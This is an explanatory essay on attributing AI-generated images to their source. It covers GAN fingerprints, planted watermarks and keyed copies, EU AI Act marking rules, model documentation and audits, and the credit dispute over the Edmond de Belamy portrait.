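Small flaws in a digital camera's sensor leave the same faint noise pattern in every photograph, which lets investigators match photographs to cameras. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, looked for a similar pattern in generated images:

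1. Generate 512 images with one model.
2. Run each image through a filter that removes noise, and subtract the result from the original. The remainder is called the residual.
3. Average the 512 residuals. Random noise mostly cancels out, and any pattern that the images share remains. This average is the model's fingerprint.
4. Extract the residual of a new image, compare it with every known fingerprint and choose the closest.

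In a test on 20 generators and two cameras, 90.3% of the images were attributed to the correct source. The figure was 90.1% after very light JPEG compression of the generated images. Most of the errors involved two versions of StarGAN, a generator that uses the same weights for all its tasks.

Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, trained a neural network on 100,000 images from each source. The network classified images as real photographs or the output of one of four types of GAN, with 99.43% accuracy for faces and 98.58% for bedrooms. Marra and colleagues' method scored 86.61% and 67.84% on the same test.

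The network could distinguish ten Progressive GANs that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Changing a single training image also produced a new fingerprint. But it could not distinguish two models that shared both their data and their starting weights. A fingerprint therefore belongs to one training run, rather than to a design or a company. A developer who retrains a model gives it a new fingerprint, and investigators then need new samples. Marra and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, has the same effect. All copies of a model file share a fingerprint, so the fingerprint cannot show whose copy made an image.

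Ordinary editing can also make the method fail. The figures below are for faces from the ten Progressive GANs, plus real photographs. Random guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

| Edit | Accuracy | Accuracy after retuning for this edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | – |
| Cropping | 46.8% | 98.3% |
| Blur | 49.6% | 97.2% |
| Added noise | 9.1% | 93.0% |
| JPEG compression, quality 10 to 75 out of 100 | 8.8% | 88.0% |
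| Random combination of edits | 19.3% | 72.6% |

Retuning helped a lot, but it relied on the investigator knowing which type of edit to expect. Someone who finds an image online rarely knows how many times people have cropped and compressed it.

Unknown generators are a bigger problem. Marra and colleagues' method always chooses the closest known source, so it would attribute an image from a new generator to an old one. In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (2020), Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues tested the 2018 network on generators it had not trained on, and it did no better than guessing at separating real images from generated ones. On a mixture of known and unknown generators, a version that could answer "unknown" was right only 17% to 60% of the time. Another detector, designed to work across generators, separated real from generated images with 82% to 96% accuracy but cannot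 name the model, which suggests that recognising an AI-generated image is easier than finding its source.

Researchers have since extended fingerprinting to diffusion models, as the review *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025) describes. *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (2026) points out that fingerprinting methods often assume access to a model's internals or training data, which outside investigators seldom have.

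### Marks planted in the training data

Developers can add their own mark to a model's outputs instead of relying on accidental patterns. Yu and colleagues first trained one network to hide a string of 100 bits in a picture and another, the decoder, to recover it. They then hid the same string in every training image and trained the generator without changing its code or its objective. The string reappeared in the generator's outputs, and the decoder recovered 98% or 99% of the bits from almost every model they tried, including StyleGAN and BigGAN, with a low of 93%.

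The discriminator probably explains this. Every real example contains the faint pattern, so an output without it looks slightly less real, and the updates push the generator to reproduce it. The developers chose this pattern, whereas CycleGAN's networks developed their faint code on their own. With two older methods of hiding data, which alter the way JPEG files store an image, the decoder recovered only 51% and 53% of the bits, about the same as guessing. Yu and colleagues think the discriminator learns only some kinds of pattern well enough to pass them on.

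The mark hardly affected image quality. The largest decline was for a generator of cat pictures, whose FID rose from 45.22 to 48.97. The mark also survived moderate editing. At least 75% of its bits could still be recovered after JPEG compression down to quality 50, or after cropping a picture from 128 pixels wide to 86.

If a mark passes from training images to outputs, a GAN that a developer trains on another company's marked images could reproduce that company's mark. An investigator might then attribute the outputs to the wrong company. Yu and colleagues did not test this, but many of the fast generators described earlier learn from another model's outputs.

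Each new string requires training a new generator, which takes three to five days. A company could mark its model this way, but making a different version for each of 10,000 customers would be impractical.

### A different key for every copy

A second proposal, from Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020), in *Responsible Disclosure of Generative Models Using Scalable Fingerprinting*, makes a new marked copy in about five seconds. It works as follows:

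1. The developer trains a StyleGAN2 generator together with two extra networks. The encoder turns a random key of 128 bits into small adjustments to the generator's weights, and the decoder tries to recover the key from the resulting picture. The key changes throughout training.
2. When someone asks for the model, the developer draws a new key and adjusts the generator's weights to match.
3. The developer records the key beside the recipient's name and sends only the adjusted generator. The encoder, decoder and training data remain private.
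4. If a harmful picture appears, the developer runs it through the decoder and compares the 128 bits with every recorded key.
5. If at least 121 bits agree with one of the keys, the developer looks up the recipient.

The training objective is

adversarial loss + latent-code loss + 2 × key loss + 2 × consistency loss

The key loss penalises bits the decoder gets wrong. The consistency loss penalises any difference between the pictures that two keys produce from the same latent code, so all recipients get nearly identical generators. The latent-code loss trains the decoder to recover the latent code as well, which encourages variety.

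The decoder recovered 99.1% of the bits from pictures of faces and slightly more from bedrooms and cats. Image quality fell a little, with the FID for faces rising from 9.37 to 11.50. In a test with 100 keyed generators, the reported attribution accuracy was 100%.

Yu and colleagues expect such keys to stay useful longer than accidental fingerprints. A developer can add any successful detector to the discriminator of its next GAN, and training then removes whatever the detector relied on. But a developer that wants to trace its own model has no reason to remove its keys.

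#### How likely is a false match?

An unrelated photograph should decode to 128 random bits, each with an even chance of agreeing with a given key. The chance that at least k bits agree is

Σ C(128, i) / 2^128, for i from k to 128

where C(128, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of 128. This gives:

| Bits that must agree | Wrong bits allowed | Chance of matching one given key | Chance of matching any of a million keys |
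|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | 7 | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 3 × 10⁻²² |
| 108 | 20 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 96 | 32 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.6% |

The 121-bit rule makes an accidental match practically impossible, but it would miss many edited pictures. When Yu and colleagues tested editing, they counted the key as intact if the decoder recovered at least 75% of its bits. By that standard, their basic version withstood JPEG compression down to quality 80. But 75% is only 96 bits, far short of the 121 needed for a match. Lowering the rule to 96 would catch these pictures, but if the developer had released a million copies, about 1 in 150 unrelated photographs would then match somebody's key. A rule of around 108 looks like a better compromise.

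These calculations assume that unrelated pictures decode to random bits. The main test used about 1,000 real photographs, too few to rule out occasional false matches. Before accusing anyone, a developer would need to run the decoder on a much larger collection, including images from other generators.

#### What does a match prove?

A genuine match shows that the picture came from a generator with a particular key, but not who ran that generator. If the key belongs to a university laboratory where 40 students share one copy, the developer can name the laboratory, but finding the student requires the laboratory's records. Someone may also have stolen the copy, or the recipient may have made a harmless picture that another person later used to deceive people. If the recipient gave a false name, the developer can't identify them from the database.

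The proposal also gives the developer a lot of power, because only the developer can check a match, and it could fabricate one by applying a recipient's key to the generator and making a new picture. The proposal includes no procedure for recipients to dispute an accusation, so a court would need more than the developer's word. If an independent body created the keyed copies and kept the keys and the encoder, the developer could not fabricate a match as easily, and the accused could ask that body to repeat the test. Publishing the decoder would also let outsiders check a match, but it would help people defeat the mark, and the proposal's security depends on keeping the decoder secret.

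#### Open weights

Keyed release suits a developer that knows its recipients. An open model is usually a single public file, so all its users have the same key or none. A developer could require people to register and give each of them a copy with its own key, but if someone reposted their copy, every picture that strangers made with it would be traced to the person who reposted it.

Recipients can also change the weights. In their earlier paper on marked training data, Yu and colleagues rounded a generator's weights and added noise to them, and the pictures degraded badly before the mark disappeared. Further training could change the generator while leaving its pictures intact. The main experiments on keyed copies tested edited pictures, not edited generators. Determined people can remove marks of every kind, so a missing key is poor evidence that a picture is real.

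### The EU rule on machine-readable marking

Until recently, developers could choose whether to mark outputs at all. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The technical solution must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. The duty doesn't depend on whether a discriminator took part in training. (Visible labels are a separate duty, which falls on deployers.)

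An amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

According to the law firm William Fry, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) exclude several kinds of output from the marking rule, namely source code, short outputs such as captions, purely machine-to-machine communications and intermediate outputs in closed production workflows. Synthetic scans that go straight from a generator into another model's training may therefore carry no mark if they never leave such a workflow.

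The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that Article 50 applies to systems and not directly to general-purpose models. If a company publishes only a model's weights and somebody else builds an image service with them, the service's provider must make sure that the outputs are marked. The provider may use a watermark that the model's developer built in, but William Fry, another law firm, notes that the provider remains responsible for demonstrating compliance.

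### Two layers of marking

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary code the Commission published on 10 June 2026, sets out how providers can comply. According to the Code, in most cases no single technique meets all four requirements, especially for content that can spread online. Signatories must therefore use at least two layers for images, audio, video and text in containers such as PDF files.

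One tracing method is signed metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture. The provider records that the content is AI-generated and adds a digital signature made with a secret key. Software can then check who signed the statement and whether anyone has altered it. This is strong evidence as long as the metadata stays with the picture, but a screenshot copies the picture without it.

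The other layer is an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. The provider can add it to a finished picture or build it into generation, as Yu and colleagues did. A watermark can survive a screenshot, but detection is statistical and can be wrong, so the two layers compensate for each other's weaknesses.

Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Very short text is exempt. A single layer is also enough for certain closed products that prevent outputs from leaving the device. In future, a provider may use one technique for everything if it proves that the technique works at least as well as the combination.

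Providers may also keep records of their outputs for later comparison, but records alone do not satisfy the Code. Detection without a mark, including detection that uses the accidental fingerprints of 2018, is also optional. Bontcheva and colleagues judged it not yet mature enough to meet the legal requirements, which is consistent with its failures with unknown generators.

Signatories normally have to prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, but for free and open-source models a notice in the documentation is enough. The Code also accepts that a system running on someone's own computer may not be able to protect its signing key. A signature from such a system is weaker evidence, because a person who extracted the key could sign false statements.

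### Checking a mark

Each signatory must offer a free tool for detecting the marks. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if the tool is expensive to run, but regulators, journalists, researchers and some others always have free access. The tool must explain its result clearly and state, where feasible, whether it found metadata or a watermark. Users can download a signed record of the result, which could be useful in a dispute. If a provider with its own tool closes down without a replacement, it must hand the tool to the authorities so that they can still check older content.

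The required marks are enough to answer the first of the three questions and, in practice, part of the second. A positive result from a company's tool shows that one of its systems made or altered the content. The Code encourages providers to include the company, the system and the time in the metadata, and allows them to include the model's version, but requires none of these. The Code does nothing to identify the user, and states that it creates no general commitment to keep prompts or records of users' activity. To find the hobbyist, investigators would still need any account records the provider has.

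### Do the marks survive ordinary use?

Signatories must test their marks against compression, screenshots, cropping, resizing, and printing and then scanning. They must also assess deliberate attacks, including copying a mark onto other content, which could make a genuine photograph appear to be AI-generated.

The Code sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test and report using their own benchmarks and industry practice, and may choose whether to involve independent experts. One provider might therefore test screenshots from a modern phone while another tests heavily compressed copies, and their figures would not be comparable. The experiments by Yu and colleagues cannot serve as a benchmark, because they used small pictures from older GANs and a different kind of mark.

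False alarms deserve as much attention as missed watermarks. Suppose a platform checks a million pictures, of which 10,000 carry a watermark. A detector that finds 90% of the watermarks and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 unmarked pictures would flag 9,000 marked pictures and 990 unmarked ones, so about a tenth of its positive results would be wrong. The Code requires providers to test on content from other sources, including other AI systems, but anyone using a detector also needs its error rate on pictures that have been compressed and edited as much as the one in question.

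### Who has signed, and who complies?

The European Commission gave its opinion on the Code on 8 July 2026 and the AI Board, which represents the member states, completed its assessment the next day, according to the law firm Morais Leitão. Both found the Code adequate. Signatories can therefore rely on it to demonstrate compliance, as the Commission explains, although signing is not conclusive proof. Other providers have to convince the authorities that their own measures are adequate.

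By 18 November 2026, the European Commission had listed 266 signatories, 103 of them for the provider section. Those 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX Schnell. NVIDIA, whose researchers made StyleGAN, and Adobe, which makes Firefly, were not on the list, though they may comply in other ways. The total is a poor measure of how much generated content carries a mark, since the 103 also include the airline Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council.

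Some providers have begun to explain how they will mark their models' outputs. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic has done so for text from Claude. But most of the systems people used last summer did not have to comply until 2 December, so there has been little time to check whether providers' marks work as promised.

Ball objects that viewers may learn nothing from a mark that only software can detect, and that many people cannot access the detectors. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to make their detection tools work together by 2 February 2027, for instance through a public signal in the content indicating which tool to use. Until then, someone with a portrait of unknown origin may have to try one company's tool after another. Even if every tool found nothing, the portrait could still have come from a generator that adds no mark.

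## What should the documentation record?

After tracing a portrait to a model, investigators still need to find out how the developer made the model. They can't tell from the weights which photographs the discriminator received or why the developer chose that checkpoint, so someone must have recorded these details. Two proposals from 2018, one for datasets and one for models, are still the usual starting point for this documentation.

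### Datasheets and model cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. It proposes that whoever assembles a dataset answer questions about its motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions include who paid for the dataset, how much the workers earned, whether the people in it consented, and which tasks it should not be used for.

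The answers are mainly for developers deciding whether to use the dataset, though they can also help policymakers and the people whose data it contains. The questions are also meant to make the dataset's creators think, so Gebru and colleagues want them to read the list before collecting any data and oppose automating the answers.

A model card does a similar job for a trained model in one or two pages. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. They want developers to break the results down by group. In their sample card for a smile detector, the smiles it reported were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. They intended the cards for companies choosing between models,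 regulators, and people seeking a remedy for harm, among others.

Model cards don't fit generators well. Mitchell and colleagues' two examples are both classifiers, whose answers can be checked against correct labels. A face generator has no correct answer, so its card can't give an error rate for older men. The nearest equivalent is to count the older men in its outputs and in its training portraits, as Jain and colleagues did for women. The section on training data matters most for a generator, but Mitchell and colleagues let developers cut it to basic details if the data are proprietary.

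### NVIDIA's records for StyleGAN2

StyleGAN2 is a good test case because NVIDIA published the training portraits, the code and the trained networks, which is more than most developers release.

The documentation of the portraits is fairly good. NVIDIA's *Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ)* lists the photographer, licence, upload date and original Flickr page for each of the 70,000 images. It prohibits using the images to develop facial recognition and explains how to get a photograph removed. But it describes the variety of ages and ethnicities only as "considerable", with no counts. People can search for their photographs by Flickr username, which doesn't help anyone whose picture a stranger uploaded. NVIDIA promises to update the dataset after a request but mentions no retraining, so a deleted portrait would presumably still influence generators that people have already downloaded.

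NVIDIA's model card, *StyleGAN2 pretrained models*, last updated in November 2024, is much worse. It covers generators of faces, animals, painted portraits and breast-cancer tissue on a single card. Its overview is the summary of the paper on StyleGAN3, a later design. Its explanation of how the model works is "Recognizes different classes of objects", which describes a classifier rather than a generator. The card names FID as the performance metric but gives no value, lists the known risks as "None Known", and confirms that the model meets the company's standards.

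NVIDIA's answers about people are no better. It lists nine protected characteristics "used to create this model", including sexual orientation and veteran status, neither of which appears in the portraits' documentation. On the page about bias, it lists only age and race. Asked whether anyone could generate or recover personal data, NVIDIA answers "None" and cites no test. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found signs of leakage in two datasets made with versions of StyleGAN2. Those versions may not have been NVIDIA's own files, but the result is reason enough to expect NVIDIA to test for leakage before answering "None". NVIDIA also marks life-critical uses "Not Applicable", although one of the generators makes images of cancer tissue.

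### Five more entries for adversarial training

Even a careful datasheet and model card would leave out most of what the discriminator rewarded. Five further entries would let an outsider reconstruct a good deal of it. For StyleGAN2's faces, the answers are mostly in the research papers and the code, not on the card:

| Entry | What an outsider can learn | What an outsider cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
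| Make-up of the real examples | The source of every portrait, and that mirroring doubled them to 140,000 | The share of each age or ethnic group, without counting |
| Losses and their weights | Each term and its weight | Little that matters |
| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | The lowest FID won | Whether a person would have chosen the same one |
| Whether the developer kept the discriminator | The download includes one version | What earlier versions rewarded |
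| How someone selected the samples | Four are hand-picked; others are random but truncated | How many pictures someone viewed to find the four |

The first entry should describe the examples as the discriminator received them, after any changes such as mirroring. Mirroring does little harm to portraits, but in chest scans it would put half the hearts on the wrong side, and the discriminator would treat those scans as real. If the "real" examples came from another model, the entry should name that model and its version. FLUX Schnell's developer has not done this.

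The documentation should record loss weights because developers change them from one dataset to the next. For example, the *Supplemental Material* (2020) to the StyleGAN2 paper lists a weight of 10 for one penalty on the discriminator when the dataset is faces, and 100 when it is churches or horses.

The documentation should record the chosen checkpoint's other scores as well as the score used to select it. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest FID from each training run. They also show two generators of cat pictures that both have an FID of 8.53 and nearly equal precision and recall, although one produces cat-shaped objects more often. These generators would tie under the lowest-FID rule, but a measure of how abruptly pictures change as the latent code moves was 924 for the worse generator and 387 for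 the better one.

NVIDIA included the discriminator in each downloadable StyleGAN3 file, along with the generator and a smoothed version of it, according to the code's documentation (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks (StyleGAN3)*, 2021). All three come from the same moment in training. Anyone who downloads a file can use the discriminator for membership tests as well as audits. The training software also saves all three networks at regular intervals, with a sheet of random samples and an FID for each, so a developer could keep a fuller history mainly by not deleting these files.

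The entry on published samples should give the truncation setting, since developers also truncate pictures that they call "uncurated". For the random StyleGAN2 samples, the researchers replaced each intermediate code w with

average code + ψ × (w − average code)

At the truncation setting used, ψ = 0.5, every face moves halfway towards the average face. In the original StyleGAN paper, Karras and colleagues did not truncate the outputs they scored, so the sample pictures show different outputs from those used to calculate the FIDs.

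### A specimen record

The record below describes a CycleGAN like those in Cohen and colleagues' tumour experiment, with tumours in 80% of the target scans. The loss weights are the ones CycleGAN's developers used. The last five entries are invented.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Translate FLAIR brain scans into T1 scans, for research |
| Source examples | Synthetic FLAIR slices, 50% with tumours |
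| Target examples | Synthetic T1 slices, 80% with tumours, not paired with the source |
| Losses and weights | Adversarial 1, cycle consistency 10 |
| Checkpoint | The last one saved; nobody compared its outputs with true T1 scans |
| Discriminators | Final versions kept; available to auditors only |
| Published samples | 20 test slices drawn at random, none replaced |
| Not for | Diagnosis |
| Approved by | Name, role and date |

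A hospital would need only the two tumour percentages to see the danger. Call the share of tumours in the source data s and the share in the target data t. If the outputs match the target data and no real tumour disappears, the share of healthy scans that gain a tumour is

(t − s) / (1 − s)

In this example, the generator adds tumours to 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of healthy scans. Suppose the hospital translates scans from 100 patients, ten of whom have tumours. If the generator treats these scans as it treated the training data, 54 of the 90 healthy patients will appear to have tumours. If t were below s, the generator would instead erase a share (s − t)/s of the real tumours.

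These figures indicate a risk rather than predict an outcome, because a real generator never matches its target exactly. Equal percentages would not prove the translator safe, because it could add a tumour to one patient's scan and remove one from another's. But anyone can do this calculation before generating any scans.

Documentation can reveal the problem only if somebody thinks to count tumours. A record that listed only age, sex and scanner type would look thorough but would not reveal it. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to name the factors likely to affect performance and explain how they chose them. For a scan translator, developers could sensibly ask a radiologist which features could change a diagnosis, then count those features in both collections.

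### Who checks the record?

Neither the datasheet proposal nor the model card proposal includes a way to verify what the documentation says. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, and Mitchell and colleagues accept that the quality of a model card depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) proposes that independent auditors examine the company, then the model before release, and then the products that people build with it. In the company audit, called a governance audit, auditors review the procedures for managing quality and risk and map who is responsible for what. They also create an audit trail of the model's development, covering its purpose, design choices, training and testing. Datasheets and model cards can supply much of the material for this trail.

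The trail and the map are much more useful together. Suppose the FLAIR and T1 scans came from different hospitals, and the trail shows that nobody compared the two collections. Without the map, the auditors could not tell whether comparing them was anyone's job.

A governance audit requires extensive access to staff and documents, and sometimes to the training data. The full report goes to the company's management and usually stays private, while regulators and downstream developers get separate reports. A hospital that bought the translator would probably have to rely on one of these separate reports. Mökander and colleagues leave open who should conduct the audits and how to make a company act on them. These are large gaps, because auditors who can only recommend changes cannot stop a release.

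In 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues described an internal audit for a company's staff to carry out before releasing a system. The staff define the scope, map the system and the people involved, collect documents such as model cards and datasheets, test the system, and then consider whether the risks are acceptable. Mökander and colleagues doubt that internal audits are enough, because outsiders may distrust the findings and managers may ignore those that threaten the business.

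Someone has to order the team to keep the discriminator's checkpoints while an adversarial training run is still going. Internal auditors are better placed to do this than external auditors, who may arrive a year later and can then only ask whether the checkpoints were kept.

### How complete are real records?

*What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least. The study also found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads, so developers have at least some commercial reason to write them.

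Counting completed sections probably makes the documentation look better than it is. NVIDIA's card would score well because nearly every field has an answer.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act makes documentation compulsory for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, so a large text-to-image model probably qualifies, but a generator that makes only faces does not. High-risk systems include those used for certain sensitive purposes, such as selecting job applicants, and those in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The EU postponed the compliance dates for high-risk systems in 2026.

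| What the provider offers | Required documentation | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| System for a listed high-risk use | Detailed technical documentation, completed before the system goes on the market | 2 December 2027 |
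| High-risk system in a regulated product | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Single-purpose generator outside these groups | No technical documentation under the Act, though the marking duty can still apply | – |

Providers of free and open-source general-purpose models can skip the first two documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary.

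A single-purpose generator can be high-risk, and the tumour translator is a likely example. If a company sold it for diagnosis, it would probably be a medical device that needs outside assessment, so it would fall under the 2028 rules. Medical-device law already requires its own technical documentation. StyleGAN2, offered as a toy for inventing faces, would fall in the last row.

For high-risk systems, the Act requires much of what a datasheet contains, including where the data came from, how the provider selected them and what their main characteristics are. It also requires the provider to state what the system is designed to optimise. The list of required information does not mention discriminators or checkpoint rules, so a provider might answer only "realistic T1 scans". It is unclear whether that would satisfy an authority, but it would leave out the information a hospital most needs.

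### Is it only paperwork?

An obvious objection is that all this documentation produces forms that nobody reads. NVIDIA's card supports the objection, because it describes a generator as recognising objects, and whoever confirmed that the model met the company's standards either missed this or did not mind it. The bias page of NVIDIA's *StyleGAN3 pretrained models* repeats the StyleGAN2 answers word for word, which suggests that someone copied them.

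Even a record that nobody reads establishes who knew what, and when. NVIDIA's researchers wrote in 2018 that their portraits inherited the biases of Flickr, but in 2024 the company's card listed no known risks. Together, the two documents show that people at NVIDIA knew of a risk six years earlier. Similarly, a developer who had signed and dated the 80% entry could not later plead ignorance of the imbalance, and a hospital that had received the record could not easily claim that nobody had told it. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, so it should still exist when a dispute begins.

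The documentation works only if it includes names and dates and nobody can change it without anyone noticing. NVIDIA's card gives the date of its last update but not the names of the people who answered the questions.

A record that can prove what developers knew also gives them a reason to write less. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet can expose its creators to legal risk. When they tested their questions at two large technology companies, product teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if these were grouped separately. After advice from outside lawyers, Gebru and colleagues also replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with questions about relevant facts.

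It seems better to ask for facts, such as what share of the target scans show tumours, than to ask whether the training data is appropriate, which is easy to answer with a simple yes. A hospital would learn something even from the answer "not counted". An auditor can also check a number with little work. If the true share is 80%, a radiologist who looks at 100 random target scans will almost always find between 70 and 90 with tumours, which is enough to show that a recorded share of 50% is wrong.

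## Who gets the credit and the blame when no one chose the output?

A record with names and dates can show who collected the training data and who approved a release, but not who deserves praise or blame for a picture that nobody planned and that was generated from random numbers. Artists and reporters argued about this in October 2018, when Christie's sold a GAN's portrait of an imaginary man, Edmond de Belamy, for $432,500. The auction house had estimated $7,000 to $10,000.

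### The portrait signed with a formula

The sellers were three 25-year-olds in Paris who worked together as Obvious. Dobush (2018), in *There’s Brewing Drama Behind That AI-Generated Painting Christie’s Sold for $432,500*, reports that they signed the portrait with the formula for the 2014 GAN objective.

The formula identifies very little as a signature, because Goodfellow and colleagues wrote it and anyone who trains a basic GAN could sign with it. It may not be the exact loss that Obvious's software used, since developers usually train the generator on the modified version. But it suited the sales pitch. Obvious's motto was "creativity isn't only for humans", and Christie's told readers in *Obvious and the interface between art and artificial intelligence* that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind".

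Many people had contributed to it:

| Who | Contribution | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The painters of about 15,000 portraits | Training examples | None |
| Ian Goodfellow and colleagues | The GAN method | Public thanks to Goodfellow |
| Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala | DCGAN, the type of GAN used | None |
| Robbie Barrat | Code adapted for making art, and a program for collecting the portraits | Public thanks |
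| Obvious | Picking, printing, signing and marketing the image | The price, less fees |
| Christie's | Approaching Obvious and promoting the sale | Fees |

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) says that all of the $432,500 went to Obvious. But that price included Christie's fees. At the rates then in effect, a winning bid of $350,000 would have come to exactly $432,500 with fees, so Obvious probably received $350,000 at most.

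The angriest dispute concerned Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer who had published both code and trained networks for generating portraits and landscapes. Hugo Caselles-Dupré, Obvious's technical lead, conceded that Obvious had changed little of the code but said making it work had taken a lot of effort. Mario Klingemann thought one could argue that Barrat had done 90% of the work.

Barrat suspected that Obvious had sold the output of one of the published networks. Caselles-Dupré said that Obvious fed the system 15,000 portraits from the 14th to the 20th century, which implies that it trained its own network. Comparing the portrait with the fingerprint of Barrat's network might have helped settle this. The comparison would have required the original image file, because a photograph of the printed canvas would probably have lost the fingerprint.

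The two sides also disagreed about permission. Obvious published a message from April 2018 asking Barrat if they could use the code. Barrat replied that the request had sounded like an open-source project, and that Obvious had left out a later message asking them for credit. A copy of the instructions for Barrat's code asks users to give credit and not to sell anything the pre-trained networks produce. It is unclear whether these terms were in place before the sale. If they were, whether Obvious broke them depends on which network made the portrait.

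The open questions were who trained the network and what the two sides had agreed, and resolving them did not require a theory of machine creativity.

Caselles-Dupré soon regretted crediting the machine. He told Bailey (2018), in *The AI Art at Christie’s Is Not What You Think*, that it was "clumsy communication" from a time when nobody was paying attention. Barrat told Bailey that his own lack of credit mattered less than the unfairness to artists whose more original work received far less publicity.

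*Plausible Disavowal*, an essay in Real Life, treats the episode as part of a more general pattern in which artists who work with AI can choose the data and keep the results that suit them, yet still present the work as something that just happened. This is mostly harmless in art, but a company whose generator insults someone could make the same excuse.

### Does calling AI an artist change who gets the credit?

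Epstein and colleagues tested how people divide credit and blame in a story modelled loosely on the Belamy sale. In the story, members of the public upload pictures to a website. Timmy, a programmer, writes image software. Alice, an artist, uses it to add a ghostly figure, blended from the uploaded pictures, to a news photograph. Casey, a curator, picks one result and takes it to auction. In one ending, the picture sells for $400,000. In the other, a court finds that it breaks copyright law and imposes a fine of the same amount. Participants rated the responsibility of each party and of the software from 1 to 7, then divided the proceeds or the fine among the humans.

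The first study's 127 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, also answered four questions about how humanlike the software seemed, such as how much it had planned the artwork. Those who rated it above the median gave it an average responsibility score of 4.75, compared with 3.03 from the rest. The link was stronger when the story ended in a fine (correlation 0.50) than when it ended in a sale (0.21), but Epstein and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance. If the difference holds up, describing software as humanlike matters more when something has gone wrong.

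A correlation can't establish that the description caused the difference, so the second study varied the description. The tool version called the software ImageBrush and had it carry out simple commands while Alice planned the artwork. The agent version called it SARA and described it as planning the artworks itself while Alice only assisted. Of the 596 people who began the study, 320 remained in the analysis after dropouts and failed attention checks.

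| Party | Responsibility in the agent version | Share of the award or fine |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Higher | Could not receive one |
| Artist | Lower | Lower |
| Programmer | Higher | Higher |
| Curator | No clear change | No clear change |
| Public | No clear change | No clear change |

Some responsibility therefore moved from the artist to the programmer, not just from people to the machine. The main shifts did not differ measurably between the award and the fine. In both versions, participants held the artist most accountable, then the curator, the programmer and the public.

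Epstein and colleagues conclude that the choice of language affects who gets the credit. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the two versions of the story also described different events. Alice planned the picture in one and gave only minor help in the other, so participants had reason to give her less credit in the second, whatever the wording. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the software's behaviour from that of the humanlike wording. A cleaner test would keep the events the same and change only the wording. The story also never mentions a discriminator, so the results concern descriptions of AI in general, not adversarial training.

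*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) gives the result even more weight, describing the artist as losing credit despite keeping the final selection. But in the story, Casey selected the picture.

The ranking is also hard to apply to the Belamy portrait. Epstein and colleagues define the artist as whoever trains the network and the curator as whoever picks the result and takes it to auction. If Obvious trained their own network, they were both. If they used Barrat's, Barrat was the artist and Obvious were only the curators.

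### Later experiments

When people assign credit and blame, how much help a creator had may matter more than whether the help came from a machine. According to *What Makes Creation Human?*, Formosa and colleagues found in 2025 that the more outside help a creator had, the less authorship and responsibility people gave that creator. This effect did not depend entirely on whether the helper was a person or an AI.

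The public ranked last in Epstein and colleagues' study, but the people who supply training data ranked much higher in a later one. In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2024) held an art competition in which some of their 432 participants made pictures with a generative model and others judged them. Participants attributed the most authorship to the model's users and to the artists whose work had been used to train it. One likely reason for the difference is that the people in the ghost story had uploaded their pictures knowing artists would use them. The later study also took place after image generators had become a public controversy.

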